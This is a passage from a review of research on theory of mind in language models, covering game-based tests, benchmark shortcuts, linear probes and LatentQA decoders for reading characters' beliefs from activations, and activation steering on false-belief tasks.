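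Games can measure functional theory of mind directly, because the player has to act and earns points for acting well. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, August 2026) reports results from an inspection game. In each of 150 rounds, the player acts as an employee and chooses whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer is a program that adapts to the player's expectations, so the player does best by anticipating how it will react.

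| Player | Average payoff, normal prompt | Average payoff, told to predict first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | not tested |

GPT-5 did about as well as the 67 people who played, while the other three models earned much less under the normal prompt. GPT-4.1 caught up when the prompt told it to predict the employer's choice before making its own. It could predict that choice better than chance, but under the normal prompt it didn't play as if it had predicted it. This looks like the gap that Riemer and colleagues describe between predicting what another player will do and acting on the prediction.

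But a higher payoff is not enough to show that a model understood its opponent. Gemini's payoff rose by more than half under the same prompt, although its predictions were worse than chance. Across people and models, the groups that switched more often between working and shirking also earned more. Making predictions may have raised Gemini's payoff partly by breaking up its habits, which would help against an opponent that learns them.

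Sohail and colleagues also used rock-paper-scissors, with the moves renamed J, Q and Z because models have biases about the usual names. The opponents reasoned at three different depths. GPT-5 adjusted to each and did better than the human players, but people had only three seconds for each choice and GPT-5 had no comparable limit. The result shows that by 2025 a model could use predictions about an opponent in a simple game with clear payoffs. Deciding whether to interrupt Noor is a different problem, since nobody has told the assistant that her belief matters or how disruptive an interruption would be.

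### Matching people's answers or their reasoning

Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "having" theory of mind. Hu and colleagues describe the ability as a function $f$ that takes someone's actions $A$ and returns the mental states $M$ behind them. A model could have theory of mind in the sense that it returns the same $M$ as people do, or in the sense that it computes $M$ with the same $f$. A stronger claim is that this $f$ contains a theory of how mental states cause actions and uses it to infer the mental states from the actions. Favourable studies have mostly compared answers, while critics have used altered stories to argue that the computation differs, so both can be right.

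Hu and colleagues compare this with multiplication. A program that looks up products in a table gives the same answers as one that multiplies, except when a product is missing from the table. Adding the missing entry fixes the error without teaching the program to multiply. Hu and colleagues want tests to target the computation behind the answers, which is hard because psychologists disagree about how people infer mental states. Some think people reason from a theory, some think they imagine what they would do themselves, and some think they go straight from visible cues to a mental state.

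Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, avoid this problem by asking only whether the model's answers could come from a single theory, right or wrong, of how mental states cause behaviour. The model doesn't have to reason like a person. Its theory should be coherent, combining beliefs, desires and costs systematically, abstract enough to carry over to new settings, and consistent whether the model reasons from mental states to actions or from actions to mental states.

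In their first setting, Jason stands next to a closed box, about 50 steps from a covered basket. Each holds apples, oranges or both. The prompt states what Jason believes is in them, what they really contain and which fruit he likes, and GPT-4o predicts which one he will open. All the combinations together make 243 prompts. GPT-4o's answers agreed best with a simple model of a rational person who weighs beliefs, desires and the effort of walking. The test was easy, since that rational person chooses the box 85% of the time, but GPT-4o agreed less well with a rule that always chose the box, and it sometimes predicted that Jason would walk to the basket when he had a reason to.

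The second setting has the same logical structure, with films instead of fruit. One screening starts in 5 minutes and the other in 90, and the character has beliefs about their genres. If GPT-4o used one abstract theory, its probabilities in one setting should predict those in the other. For actions, the correlation was only 0.48. When GPT-4o had to infer mental states from actions, the correlation was 0.78 for beliefs but 0.18 for desires. This isn't quite a fair test of abstraction, because walking 50 steps is a much smaller burden than waiting another 85 minutes, so someone with a good theory could be more confident in one setting than in the other.

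The consistency test avoids this difficulty by staying within one setting. If $m$ is the mental state to infer, $a$ the action and $n$ the other mental states, then Bayes' rule gives

$$P(m \mid a, n) \propto P(a, n \mid m)\, P(m)$$

Muchovej and colleagues used GPT-4o's own action predictions to work out what it should infer about mental states, then compared this with its actual inferences. The two did not agree closely in either setting. The researchers also tried a more lenient test that doesn't assume Bayesian reasoning. Suppose GPT-4o sees a character go to the later film, which he believes is a romance, and infers that he likes action films. This odd inference passes if GPT-4o, given the same belief and desire, predicts that he will go to the later film. On this test, GPT-4o fell short of the near-perfect agreement that a single theory would produce.

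This is better evidence against a unified theory than a wrong answer about Sam's popcorn, because GPT-4o contradicted itself rather than an official answer. But the experiment tested only GPT-4o, in November 2024, and the model gave short answers without reasoning first. Muchovej and colleagues expect other models to behave similarly but haven't tested any. People also contradict themselves, and the experiment didn't measure how consistent they are on the same prompts.

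### What 41 models learned from text

Most of the studies so far cover a handful of models, so it is hard to say what training on text generally produces. Trott and colleagues tested 41 open-weight models from five families (Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5). They used 12 scenarios like the one in which Marta moves David's wine, each in 16 versions.

A model counted as sensitive to David's knowledge if its probabilities for the two locations shifted reliably between the versions where he saw the move and those where he didn't. Fourteen of the 41 models (34%) met this standard, and all of them shifted in the right direction. A sensitive model can still get many stories wrong if the shift is too small to change which location is more probable. Average accuracy over all 41 models was 56.4%, not far above guessing. The best model, an OLMo 2 with 13 billion weights, reached 74.5%,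 compared with 82.7% for people.

Larger models scored higher, by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. After accounting for size, neither the amount of training text nor instruction tuning made a reliable difference. But size did not fully predict scores. The best model had less than half as many weights as the largest OLMo 2. When Trott and colleagues added seven larger models, including versions of Llama with 70 billion weights, all seven were sensitive, but none scored above 73.4%.

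The study also asked how much of the human pattern could come from the statistics of language. If people answer false-belief questions just by drawing on regularities in text, then a good model of text should predict their answers, and knowing whether David saw the move should add nothing. In simplified form, the test is

$$\text{logit}\, P(\text{person says "garage"}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 K + \beta_2 L + \dots$$

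where $K$ records whether David saw the move and $L$ is the difference between the model's log probabilities for the two locations. If language statistics were enough, $\beta_1$ would be close to zero. For all 41 models, including $K$ still improved the predictions. On its own, the best model's $L$ explained 26% of the variation in people's answers from one passage to another.

By contrast, "David thinks" pushed people towards the original location by an amount almost exactly in the middle of the models' range. Trott and colleagues suggest that a model can learn this association from text because writers often use "thinks" for doubtful or false beliefs. Working out what David knows may require understanding the whole situation, which could be harder to learn from text.

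These results show that training on text can produce some sensitivity to what a character knows. They don't rule out that it could produce as much as people have, because the sample leaves out the strongest models, and Trott and colleagues limit their claims to the models they tested. Testing stronger commercial models wouldn't show whether language statistics alone are enough, since companies also train those models in many other ways and don't disclose all the details.

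### Training models to pass

Researchers can also find out what a test requires by training a small model on it and seeing what the model learns. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights on 3,200 questions from Hi-ToM and ExploreToM, another set of generated stories. They used reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers in the required format without prescribing any reasoning. They trained the models on questions up to third-order beliefs and reserved fourth-order questions for testing.

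The smallest model went from 24% to 86% on the fourth-order questions, far above GPT-4o's 46%. But it had nearly stopped writing out its reasoning, and it often just repeated the answer or echoed the prompt. The responses of a model with 1.5 billion weights became 88% shorter while its Hi-ToM score rose from 41% to 79%. Lu and colleagues call this "reasoning collapse". The two models with 7 billion weights kept writing at length, and the better one often kept track of who had seen what.

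To test whether the written reasoning was useful, Lu and colleagues gave it to another model, GPT-4o-mini, which scored 30.5% on these questions by itself. With reasoning from the better 7-billion-parameter model, it scored 92%, or 77% with the conclusion removed. Reasoning from a 3-billion-parameter model helped less, giving 76% with the conclusion and 56% without. Yet the small models could score well without good reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers alone did about as well as reinforcement learning, and even the smallest model reached 88% on fourth-order questions.

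Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found a likely explanation in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*. A model trained on Hi-ToM did better on third- and fourth-order questions than on first- and second-order ones, which makes little sense if it works through each layer of belief. The answer was nearly always the place where the object was when the outermost character, whose belief contains all the others, left the room. Always giving that location scores 95% on Hi-ToM and 99% on its third- and fourth-order questions. This fits You and colleagues' finding that very few of the fourth-order questions require four separate steps.

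They then searched eight datasets for similar shortcuts. A language model proposed simple rules, and the researchers tested each rule on held-out questions. They counted a rule as a shortcut if it beat both guessing and always giving the most common answer by at least 20 percentage points. They also checked whether surface features, such as an option's length or the words it shares with the story, gave away the correct answer. Four of the eight datasets had serious problems: ToMi, Hi-ToM, FANToM and ExploreToM.

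Models don't necessarily use a shortcut that a test allows. GPT-4o scored 69% on Hi-ToM in Lu and colleagues' study, so it can't have been following a rule that scores 95%. Training makes a model more likely to use a shortcut, because it reinforces any method that works. When Zhong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on ExploreToM, its score on that test rose from 62% to about 95%, but its score on Hi-ToM fell from 44% to about 35%. If the model had learned to track beliefs in general, its Hi-ToM score should have risen too.

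Reinforcement learning helped more on the four datasets in which the researchers found no shortcuts. The next table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on one of these, OpenToM. For the third column, the researchers trained the model only on first-order questions. For the last, they changed a detail of each story so that the correct answer also changed, for example from "like" to "dislike".

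| Training | OpenToM | Second-order, after first-order training | Altered stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 46% | 46% |
| Correct answers only | 83% | 65% | 66% |
| Reinforcement learning with written reasoning | 89% | 74% | 81% |

Reinforcement learning without written reasoning reached only 79% on OpenToM, so the reasoning seems to help. The model trained with reasoning also improved from 67.5% to 70.4% on ToMATO, a set of conversations it hadn't trained on, while the one trained on answers alone dropped to 56.8%. The gain is modest but hard to explain by a rule that works only for OpenToM. Training can therefore teach something that carries over to other tests, provided the training data don't reward an easier solution. "Shortcut-free" here means free of the shortcuts this search could find, and the search relied on a language model to propose them.

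### What answers alone can't settle

Researchers could resolve several of these disputes with more and better tests, without looking inside a model. They can give people and newer models the same stories about transparent containers, repeat the consistency tests with reasoning models, and measure whether an assistant acts on what it predicts.

The dispute about computation is over which procedure a model uses to reach its answers. It might represent Noor's belief separately from the facts, or it might use the rule that people who miss a change expect things to be as they left them. If both procedures give the same answers on every story in a test, the score doesn't show which one the model uses. A new story may rule out one shortcut, and more stories can make any shortcut less plausible, but a more elaborate one could still fit all the answers.

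Wrong answers can also have more than one cause. When a model answers that Sam expects chocolate in a transparent bag, it may have failed to infer that she can see the popcorn, or it may have inferred this but still answered from the label. Researchers can add a sentence saying that Sam sees the popcorn, but if the model then answers correctly, the sentence might have supplied the missing inference or drawn attention away from the label.

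A model's written reasoning also doesn't prove whether it tracked the characters' beliefs or took a shortcut, since reasoning models sometimes leave out what led to their answer, as de Haan and colleagues note. Lu and colleagues suspect that their smallest models relied on simple rules, and the shortcut in Hi-ToM makes this likely. But a model that writes only "the blue pantry", without any reasoning, could still have computed in its activations what each character believes.

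## Can a character's belief be read from the activations, and in which layers?

Mistral-7B-Instruct answered only a third of BigToM's false-belief questions correctly. Its activations might still have represented Noor's belief about the milk separately from the facts, even if its answers didn't reflect this. To check, researchers train probes on the activations. In models with 7 to 13 billion weights, the best probes use the middle layers and are right about four times out of five when predicting whether Noor would think a statement is true. A 2026 study of negotiation and persuasion instead found this sort of information in the earliest layers. Two differences explain most of the disagreement. The 2026 study's labels are easier to recover from the words of the text, and it used an entire language model to read the activations.

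### How a linear probe works

Zhu and colleagues pair each story with a short statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk". They give Mistral both texts together, without any question or instruction, and record its activations at the last token, the only position from which a head can attend to the entire story and statement. Mistral has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so every text yields 1,024 vectors, one per head.

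Each head gets its own probe, a logistic regression:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(x \cdot w + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the head's vector, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length and $b$ is a constant. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so $\hat{y}$ can serve as the probability that the statement is true. Training chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy over $N$ labelled texts,

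$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i \log \hat{y}_i + (1 - y_i)\log(1 - \hat{y}_i)\big]$$

which is large when the probe is confident and wrong. Only the probe learns, and the language model stays as it was. The finished probe calls a statement true whenever $x \cdot w + b$ is positive. In geometric terms, it splits the space of possible activations with a flat boundary, and $w$ points straight across that boundary from "false" to "true". The researchers then score the probe on stories it did not train on, because a probe with many weights and few stories could simply memorise the answers.

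Every text has one label for Noor and one for the oracle, and Zhu and colleagues fit a separate probe to each. Each label is +1 for "true" or −1 for "false". Let $s$ be +1 if Noor sees the swap and −1 if she misses it. Let $n$ be +1 if the statement names the new milk (almond) and −1 if it names the old milk (oat).

| Text | $s$ | $n$ | Oracle's label | Noor's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap; "almond milk" | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
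| Noor sees the swap; "oat milk" | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Noor misses the swap; "almond milk" | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Noor misses the swap; "oat milk" | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The oracle's label is $n$. The pitcher ends up with almond milk in both versions, so the label depends only on the statement. Noor's label is the product $s \cdot n$. One of the two statements is always true for her and the other false, but which one is true depends on whether she sees the swap, so neither factor alone predicts her label.

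A linear probe can't multiply $s$ by $n$. Suppose the activations held $s$ and $n$ as two separate directions and nothing else useful. To label all four texts correctly for Noor, the probe would need $w_s s + w_n n + b$ to be positive in the first and last rows and negative in the middle two. Adding the two positive conditions gives $b > 0$, and adding the two negative ones gives $b < 0$. No linear probe can satisfy both, so it gets at most three rows right, or 75%. A linear probe that beats 75% on new stories must therefore rely on something in the activations that already combines what Noor saw with the content of the statement.

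### Finding both views in Mistral-7B

The oracle's view was easy to decode. Many heads in all but the first layers encode it, and decoding from the best head, in layer 14, was 97.8% accurate on average over 100 random splits of the stories into training and validation sets.

High oracle accuracy is weak evidence that the model keeps track of the facts, though. The oracle's label records whether the statement describes the situation after the event. In the examples that Zhu and colleagues print, the event is a setback, such as a monkey eating the ripe mangoes, a wave damaging the coral, or a cold night wilting the flowers. The statement that is true for the oracle is therefore the unwelcome one, and a probe could score well by telling bad news from good news, even if the activations held no record of what happened in the story.

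Noor's view was much harder to decode. Probes on most heads did no better than guessing, but Zhu and colleagues reported validation accuracies over 80% for a group of heads in the middle layers. Picking the best of 1,024 heads on a single split favours heads that scored well by chance, and over 100 splits the best head averaged 78.3%. The ten best heads were all in layer 10. The top one scored 80.7% on true-belief texts and 76.2% on false-belief texts, so its probe can't have been reading the oracle's view instead of Noor's. That would have given nearly 100% on the first and nearly 0% on the second.

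Zhu and colleagues found that their ten best heads all beat a 75% baseline by a statistically significant margin. As 75% is also the most a linear probe could get from $s$ and $n$ held separately, these heads seem to carry some combination of the two. The margin is only 1.5 to 3.5 points, but 75% is a demanding baseline, because if the four rows are equally common, a logistic regression on $s$ and $n$ alone ends up with weights of zero and scores about 50%. A bigger reservation is that all 100 splits reuse the same stories, so the narrow confidence intervals don't show how the probes would do on stories from another source.

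They also trained a probe to predict both labels at once. It has four outputs, one for each row of the table, and turns their scores into probabilities:

$$\hat{y} = \text{softmax}(xW + b)$$

The best head, in layer 12, reached 79.0% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. Zhu and colleagues take this to mean that single heads can encode both views jointly, including whether Noor and the oracle agree. But they agree exactly when Noor sees the swap, and the presence or absence of the word "not" is enough to tell whether she did.

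More generally, a linear probe can recognise all four rows from $s$ and $n$ alone by giving the row with values $s^*$ and $n^*$ the score $s^* s + n^* n$, which is highest for the correct row. The activations need not contain Noor's belief, because the researchers multiply the two values themselves when they label the first and last rows "true for Noor". The more impressive-looking four-class result is therefore weaker evidence than the 78.3% that the model represents what Noor believes.

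Zhu and colleagues also tried a non-linear probe, a small network with one hidden layer of 256 units. Accuracy rose overall, and they infer that some heads represent beliefs in a more complex form. The same caution applies here, since the probe itself can multiply $s$ by $n$, and part of the improvement may come from that.

Zhu and colleagues also found evidence against the simplest alternative, that a head just detects the word "not". They repeated the four-class probing on ToMi, whose stories don't use phrases like "does not see". In their example, Evelyn leaves the cellar before Owen moves a belt from the bathtub to an envelope. Heads that did well on BigToM also did well on ToMi, with a correlation of 0.86, although the directions that the probes found were only moderately similar. Probing the best heads therefore works for more than one way of saying that somebody missed something. But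 these heads may just gather a lot of information from the text, which would make almost any label easier to decode from them.

The researchers then traced which words of the story most affect the activations along the direction for "true for Noor, false for the oracle". These were mainly words about what Noor wants, what she first does, what changes and whether she notices the change. A reader would need these words to work out her belief, but some of them also determine $s$ and $n$, so this result doesn't show which of the two explanations is right.

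### Twelve models and two controls

Bortoletto and colleagues applied the same method to twelve models from the Pythia and Llama-2 families, but trained one probe per layer on the residual stream instead of one per attention head.

The oracle's view was again easy to read, with accuracy rising to nearly 100% within the first layers. Even the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million weights, reached 95%. A model that small can't follow much of a story, which fits the suspicion that these labels are predictable from the statement's wording. Accuracy for the protagonist started low, rose in the intermediate layers and was generally higher in larger models. It reached about 80% for Llama-2-13B but only about 60% for Pythia-12B, which was trained on about a seventh as much text. Pythia-12B's score is well under the 75% ceiling, so it gives no reason to think that the model had combined what the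 character saw with the content of the statement.

The largest of these probes has 16,385 parameters, while BigToM's 200 scenarios provide only 800 texts like the four in the table. A probe with that many parameters can fit its training set perfectly even if the activations contain nothing relevant. Bortoletto and colleagues therefore ran a control task from Hewitt and Liang (2019). They shuffled the labels, trained new probes on them and tested their accuracy. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the shuffled ones. The probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at chance, so the Llama-2 probes were selective. Accuracy for Pythia was too low to tell whether its probes were selective.

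This control is easy to pass. No probe can predict randomly assigned labels on unseen texts, so even a badly overfitted one should score about 50%. A higher score would have revealed a fault in the experiment, such as test texts leaking into training. The control doesn't show whether a probe reads a representation of Noor's belief or something else that goes with the label, because shuffling breaks the label's connection to both. Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that their probes capture structured representations of belief "rather than spurious correlations", but shuffled labels rule out only the spurious patterns that a probe memorises from its training set.

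As a second control, the researchers reduced the number of weights in the probe. They used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the activations vary most, and kept only the first 2, 10, 100 or 1,000. Probes trained on these reduced sets generally recovered most of the original accuracy, so the result doesn't depend on thousands of free weights. This suggests that the relevant information lies in a fairly small part of the space, though that information could be a correlate of belief rather than belief itself.

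The study's changes to the prompt may be its most informative part. None of them alters the correct labels, so a robust representation should persist across them.

| Change | What the researchers add to the text | Expected effect | Accuracy for the protagonist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ten random tokens before the statement | Lower | Generally lower |
| Misleading | A second statement, from another story | Lower | Lower in all models |
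| Time specification | A note that the statement refers to the end of the story | Higher | Generally lower |
| Initial belief | "Noor believes that the pitcher contains oat milk" | Higher | Higher |

The time specification should have helped, since "The pitcher contains oat milk" is true at the beginning of Noor's story and false at the end. Accuracy for the oracle stayed high, dropping only to around 95% with the misleading statement. Bortoletto and colleagues call the representations of other people's beliefs "brittle". The contrast with the oracle may have more to do with how the labels are determined than with whose view they describe. The statement alone is enough to identify "wilted flowers" as bad news, while Noor's label depends on two distant parts of the text, which gives extra tokens more chances to interfere.

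### Middle layers in other models

Similar results come from models that process video. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced GridToM, a set of 1,296 short videos with written descriptions in which two characters move between three rooms. A closed door hides everything behind it, so the researchers know what each character has perceived. Probes on the attention heads of LLaVA-Next-Video could decode the protagonist's belief from the middle layers through the last, but not from the first ones. The team suggests that the information lasts to the end because the grid world is so simple. Their labels differ from those for Noor because an example counts as correct only if it has both the right character's perspective and the right inference. A probe could therefore partly succeed by detecting a mismatched perspective. *Video-Only ToM* (2026) also probed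 attention heads and found the middle layers most informative on three theory-of-mind tasks.

Properties other than a character's beliefs can also be easiest to read from the middle layers. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes a classifier by Bürger and colleagues that separated true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy using layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. The middle layers may simply be where a model has finished computing what a sentence means and how it relates to the text before it.

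### Why one study points to the earliest layers

In *CoSToM*, Li, Shi and Deng (2026) reached the opposite conclusion for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used conversations in which people negotiate or try to persuade each other, labelled with each speaker's beliefs, desires and intentions. In the negotiations, two people divide up food, water and firewood for a camping trip, and the model has to identify how much each person wants each item.

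Their main method uses two copies of the same model. The first reads the dialogue $x$, and the researchers take its activations at layer $\ell$. They insert these into the second copy, which receives a question $q$ in words and has to answer it from the activations:

$$\tilde{y}_\ell = f_{\text{dec}}\big(q \mid h^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}(x)\big)$$

The second copy never gets the text of the dialogue, and neither copy receives further training for these measurements. If the second copy answers correctly, the activations at layer $\ell$ must contain enough information for a language model to find the answer.

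For Llama-3, accuracy on the first speaker's desires was 37% at layer 0, peaked at 41% at layer 2 and was 39% at layer 6. It then fell to 22% at layer 10, 8% at layer 15 and 2% at layer 24. Li, Shi and Deng conclude that mental-state information is mainly in the early layers and decays in the deeper ones. The pattern is less clear in Qwen2.5, whose accuracy on beliefs in the negotiations stayed between 21% and 28% through layer 20.

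They also report that, for the persuader in Llama-3, accuracy peaks at layer 2 for beliefs, layer 4 for desires and layer 6 for intentions, and they compare this order with how people's understanding develops. But the differences between layers are tiny. For example, accuracy on intentions was 43.4% at layer 6 and 42.4% at layer 2.

A linear probe can do little more than compute a weighted sum of the activations, but a second copy of Llama-3 can reason about what they contain. Activations at layer 0 have passed through at most one layer, so they contain little beyond the words and their order. Yet the second copy scored nearly as well with them as the row of results labelled "Base", presumably the unmodified model reading the dialogue as text. For the persuaded person's intentions, the two scores were 88.5% and 87.8%. Most likely, the early layers preserve the dialogue in a form the second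 copy can read, and the copy infers the mental states itself.

Deep layers may still contain the information despite their low scores, but in a form that the second copy never learned to read. The second copy could still guess if it got nothing from the activations, so a score of 2% suggests that inserting them disrupted its answers.

An earlier study, *Beyond Words* (Jafari, Hua and colleagues, 2025), makes it possible to check this. It used LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024. LatentQA also gives one language model's activations and a written question to a second model, but here the researchers trained the second model on dialogues with known answers, so it could learn to read the layer the activations came from. The second model received the activations at every token of the dialogue, while the linear probes trained for comparison received only those at the last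 token.

Both studies include camping negotiations and Llama-3 models with 8 billion weights. The table shows how often, in per cent, each method recovered the first and the second speaker's priorities for the three items.

| Method | Layer 5 or 6 | Layer 15 | Layer 24 or 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the last token (Jafari and colleagues) | 12 / 21 | 10 / 23 | 18 / 28 |
| LatentQA, trained decoder (Jafari and colleagues) | 63 / 55 | 62 / 70 | 43 / 28 |
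| Untrained copy of the model (Li, Shi and Deng) | 39 / 35 | 8 / 7 | 2 / 8 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable because the studies divided and labelled their dialogues differently, but the difference at layer 15 is large enough to matter. The untrained copy recovered almost nothing there, while the trained decoder did as well as it had at layer 5 for one speaker and better for the other. Information about what the speakers want is therefore still present well beyond the early layers, and the apparent decay in CoSToM's results is at least partly due to its method failing to read that information.

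LatentQA did best at the middle layer in five of six comparisons across three sizes of Llama-3 and two datasets. One dataset consists of haggling over second-hand goods, and the decoder has to recover the price each party has in mind. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the decoder explained none of the variation in prices from layer 5 but over 90% from layer 15. But speakers sometimes state their price outright, so the decoder may only have had to copy the number.

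With a trained decoder, it is also harder to tell whether the language model or the decoder inferred the speaker's mental state. The decoder has billions of weights, takes input from every token and has learned from labelled examples how such negotiations go. Jafari and colleagues argue that it outperforms the linear probes because a single component, such as the last token's vector, holds too little of a speaker's mental state. The decoder's own reasoning could equally explain the lead, because the decoder both receives more of the activations than the probes do and can do more with them.

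Jafari and colleagues also found that linear probes did better in deeper layers, which would be a third answer to the disputed question of which layers work best. For the negotiations, this finding rests on very low scores. Three items can be ranked in six orders, so guessing is right about 17% of the time for one speaker and 3% for both. The linear probes scored between 10% and 28% for one speaker and between 2% and 5% for both. They did better on prices, where the deepest layer was ahead in the two smaller models but not clearly so in the largest. These results give little indication of which layer is best for a linear probe on such conversations.

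Li, Shi and Deng also trained linear classifiers, and they report that these too scored higher on the early layers. The score was usable information, which measures how much the activations reduce a classifier's uncertainty about the label. A linear classifier can't do the reasoning that a second copy of Llama can, so this result needs another explanation, which may lie in the labels.

In one camping negotiation, a speaker says he would like more firewood to keep his dog warm. That sentence is enough to correctly label both his desire, firewood, and the other speaker's belief about what he wants, since she has just heard him say it. Early layers can register the request because the relevant words are next to each other. By contrast, nothing in the story states Noor's belief, and the model has to combine distant parts of the text to infer it.

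Much of the disagreement thus arises because the studies measure where different things become readable. The early layers hold the words from which a capable decoder can infer what people want. In the middle layers, a linear probe can identify what is true from Noor's perspective, though it is too simple to make that inference itself. The middle-layer result is therefore better evidence about the model's own processing. To settle the matter, researchers would have to use both methods on the same stories, including some in which a character holds a false belief, which none of these studies did.

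### Noor's belief or something that goes with it?

Even a linear probe that scored well above 75% might be detecting only that Noor missed the swap, which a model can register without inferring what she believes. *CARD* (2026) found a similar gap between knowledge and belief in the answers of four models that process images and text. In one of its scenarios, a character holds a lever that controls a gate and may be too far away to see whether a traveller has passed through. The models' answers about what a character knew matched what that character could see, but their answers about what the character believed matched what had really happened. A probe for "did not see" would presumably have succeeded on these models, even though their answers about belief didn't reflect what the character had seen.

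The calculation with $s$ and $n$ rules out "did not see" as the whole explanation for a protagonist probe scoring above 75%. One other possible explanation is that the probe detects how well the statement fits the text. Zhu and colleagues introduce the statement with the word "Belief:", and after a story in which Noor misses the swap, "oat milk" is a more natural continuation than "almond milk". Because the model is trained to predict text, its activations at the last token may encode that the words were expected. This isn't a trivial shortcut, since the model would still have to be sensitive to what Noor missed. But the probe would then have found a judgement about the text, rather than a record of Noor's belief that the model could use to predict what she does next.

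The combination of $s$ and $n$ may also have no function. A large network combines its inputs in many ways, and some of these combinations will happen to match a label that nobody trained the model to compute. Shuffled labels don't test for this. A better control would be a label that combines two unrelated facts from the story in the same way, such as whether Noor saw the swap and whether the customer paid in cash. If probes could decode that label as well as they decode her belief, an accuracy of 78% would be much weaker evidence that the model represents her belief.

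Researchers could also vary the wording by testing a probe trained on Noor's story on Steele and colleagues' stories about Carol, where detecting the word "not" would not help. Another useful check is consistency across questions, and the results so far are poor. When Jafari and colleagues used LatentQA on the middle layer of the 8-billion-weight Llama-3 with FANToM, the decoder answered all six types of question about a fact correctly in only 16.4% of cases. Its accuracy on single types of question was often above 60%, so a correct answer to one question doesn't guarantee that the decoder has recovered a coherent picture of who knows what.

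The model may not use the information a probe can read from its activations. A probe on Mistral's best head identified the protagonist's view in 76% of false-belief texts, but the model answered only 33% of false-belief questions correctly. The comparison is a little unfair to the model, because the probe learned from labelled examples and the model had none. Still, Mistral should have done much better if its answers had been based on the information in that head.

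## Do a model's answers depend on these representations?

To test whether a model uses the information that probes can read, researchers change its activations or weights and check whether its answers change too. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, adding vectors to 16 attention heads doubled accuracy on false-belief questions, but most of this gain looks like a new preference between the two answers rather than better tracking of what characters know. Another steering method improved Llama-2-13B-chat in a way that such a preference can't explain. In one study, altering a tiny share of the weights mostly damaged the models' general ability to process text.

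### Two ways to steer a model

Zhu and colleagues used inference-time intervention, a method that Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced in 2023 to make models more truthful. They ranked Mistral's attention heads by how well their probes did on validation stories and kept the best 16. Each time the model produces a token, the method adds a vector to the output of each chosen head, so that the head contributes

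$$W_O\Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_V h_j + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta\Big)$$

to the residual stream. The sum is the head's usual output. The direction $\theta$ comes from the weights of the head's probe, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push.

Bortoletto and colleagues preferred contrastive activation addition, which Rimsky and colleagues introduced in 2023 and which needs no probes. It starts from pairs of texts with the same beginning $p$, such as the Noor story, and two different endings. One ending, $c^+$, is the desired answer and the other, $c^-$, is the wrong one. The steering vector for layer $\ell$ is the average difference between their activations:

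$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c^+,\,c^-)\in D}\big[h_\ell(p, c^+) - h_\ell(p, c^-)\big]$$

The researchers then add $\alpha v_\ell$ to the residual stream at every token after the prompt. For Llama-2-70B, this method requires 80 vectors, one per layer, whereas inference-time intervention requires 5,120 probes, one per attention head.

Both methods add the same vectors to every story in a test, so the vectors can't encode what a particular character, such as Noor, believes. They can only change how the model uses the information it has extracted from the text. A successful edit also doesn't prove that the unedited model relies on the same direction, because a large edit can move activations to values they never reach otherwise.

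An intervention can also change a score for reasons that have little to do with belief:

| Possible reason | Control that would expose it |
|---|---|
| Any disturbance of the same size has this effect | Random directions or randomly chosen weights |
| The model now favours the original state, or the real one | True-belief stories, scored together with the false-belief ones |
| The model favours one option letter | Matched stories whose correct answers have different letters |
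| The model no longer replies in the required format | A separate count of invalid replies, or a comparison of the two answers' probabilities |
| A general ability has improved or suffered | Questions about the same stories that don't involve beliefs, and unrelated tests |

### Steering Mistral towards the original state

Zhu and colleagues tried several directions on BigToM's forward belief task, with 100 stories in each condition. The last column of the table is a measure of sensitivity calculated from their results.

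| Direction added | True belief | False belief | Joint accuracy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% | 1.2 |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% | 1.4 |
| True for the protagonist | 96% | 30% | 29% | 1.2 |
| False for the oracle | 84% | 49% | 41% | 1.0 |
| True for the protagonist and false for the oracle | 85% | 66% | 58% | 1.4 |

The joint direction, in the last row, doubled the false-belief score and nearly doubled joint accuracy. Random directions had almost no effect, so disturbing these heads isn't enough to produce the gains. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the joint direction is central to the model's reasoning about beliefs.

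The rise in joint accuracy shows that the steered model didn't always name the original state, but a milder bias towards that state could still explain the rise. Suppose Mistral already gave "oat milk" a slightly higher probability when Noor missed the swap than when she saw it, but had such a strong preference for the real state that it usually answered "almond milk" even when she missed it. Weakening that preference by the same amount in every story would correct many false-belief answers and make only a few true-belief answers wrong.

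Psychologists separate sensitivity from bias with signal detection theory. If $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, sensitivity is

$$d' = z(\text{true-belief accuracy}) + z(\text{false-belief accuracy})$$

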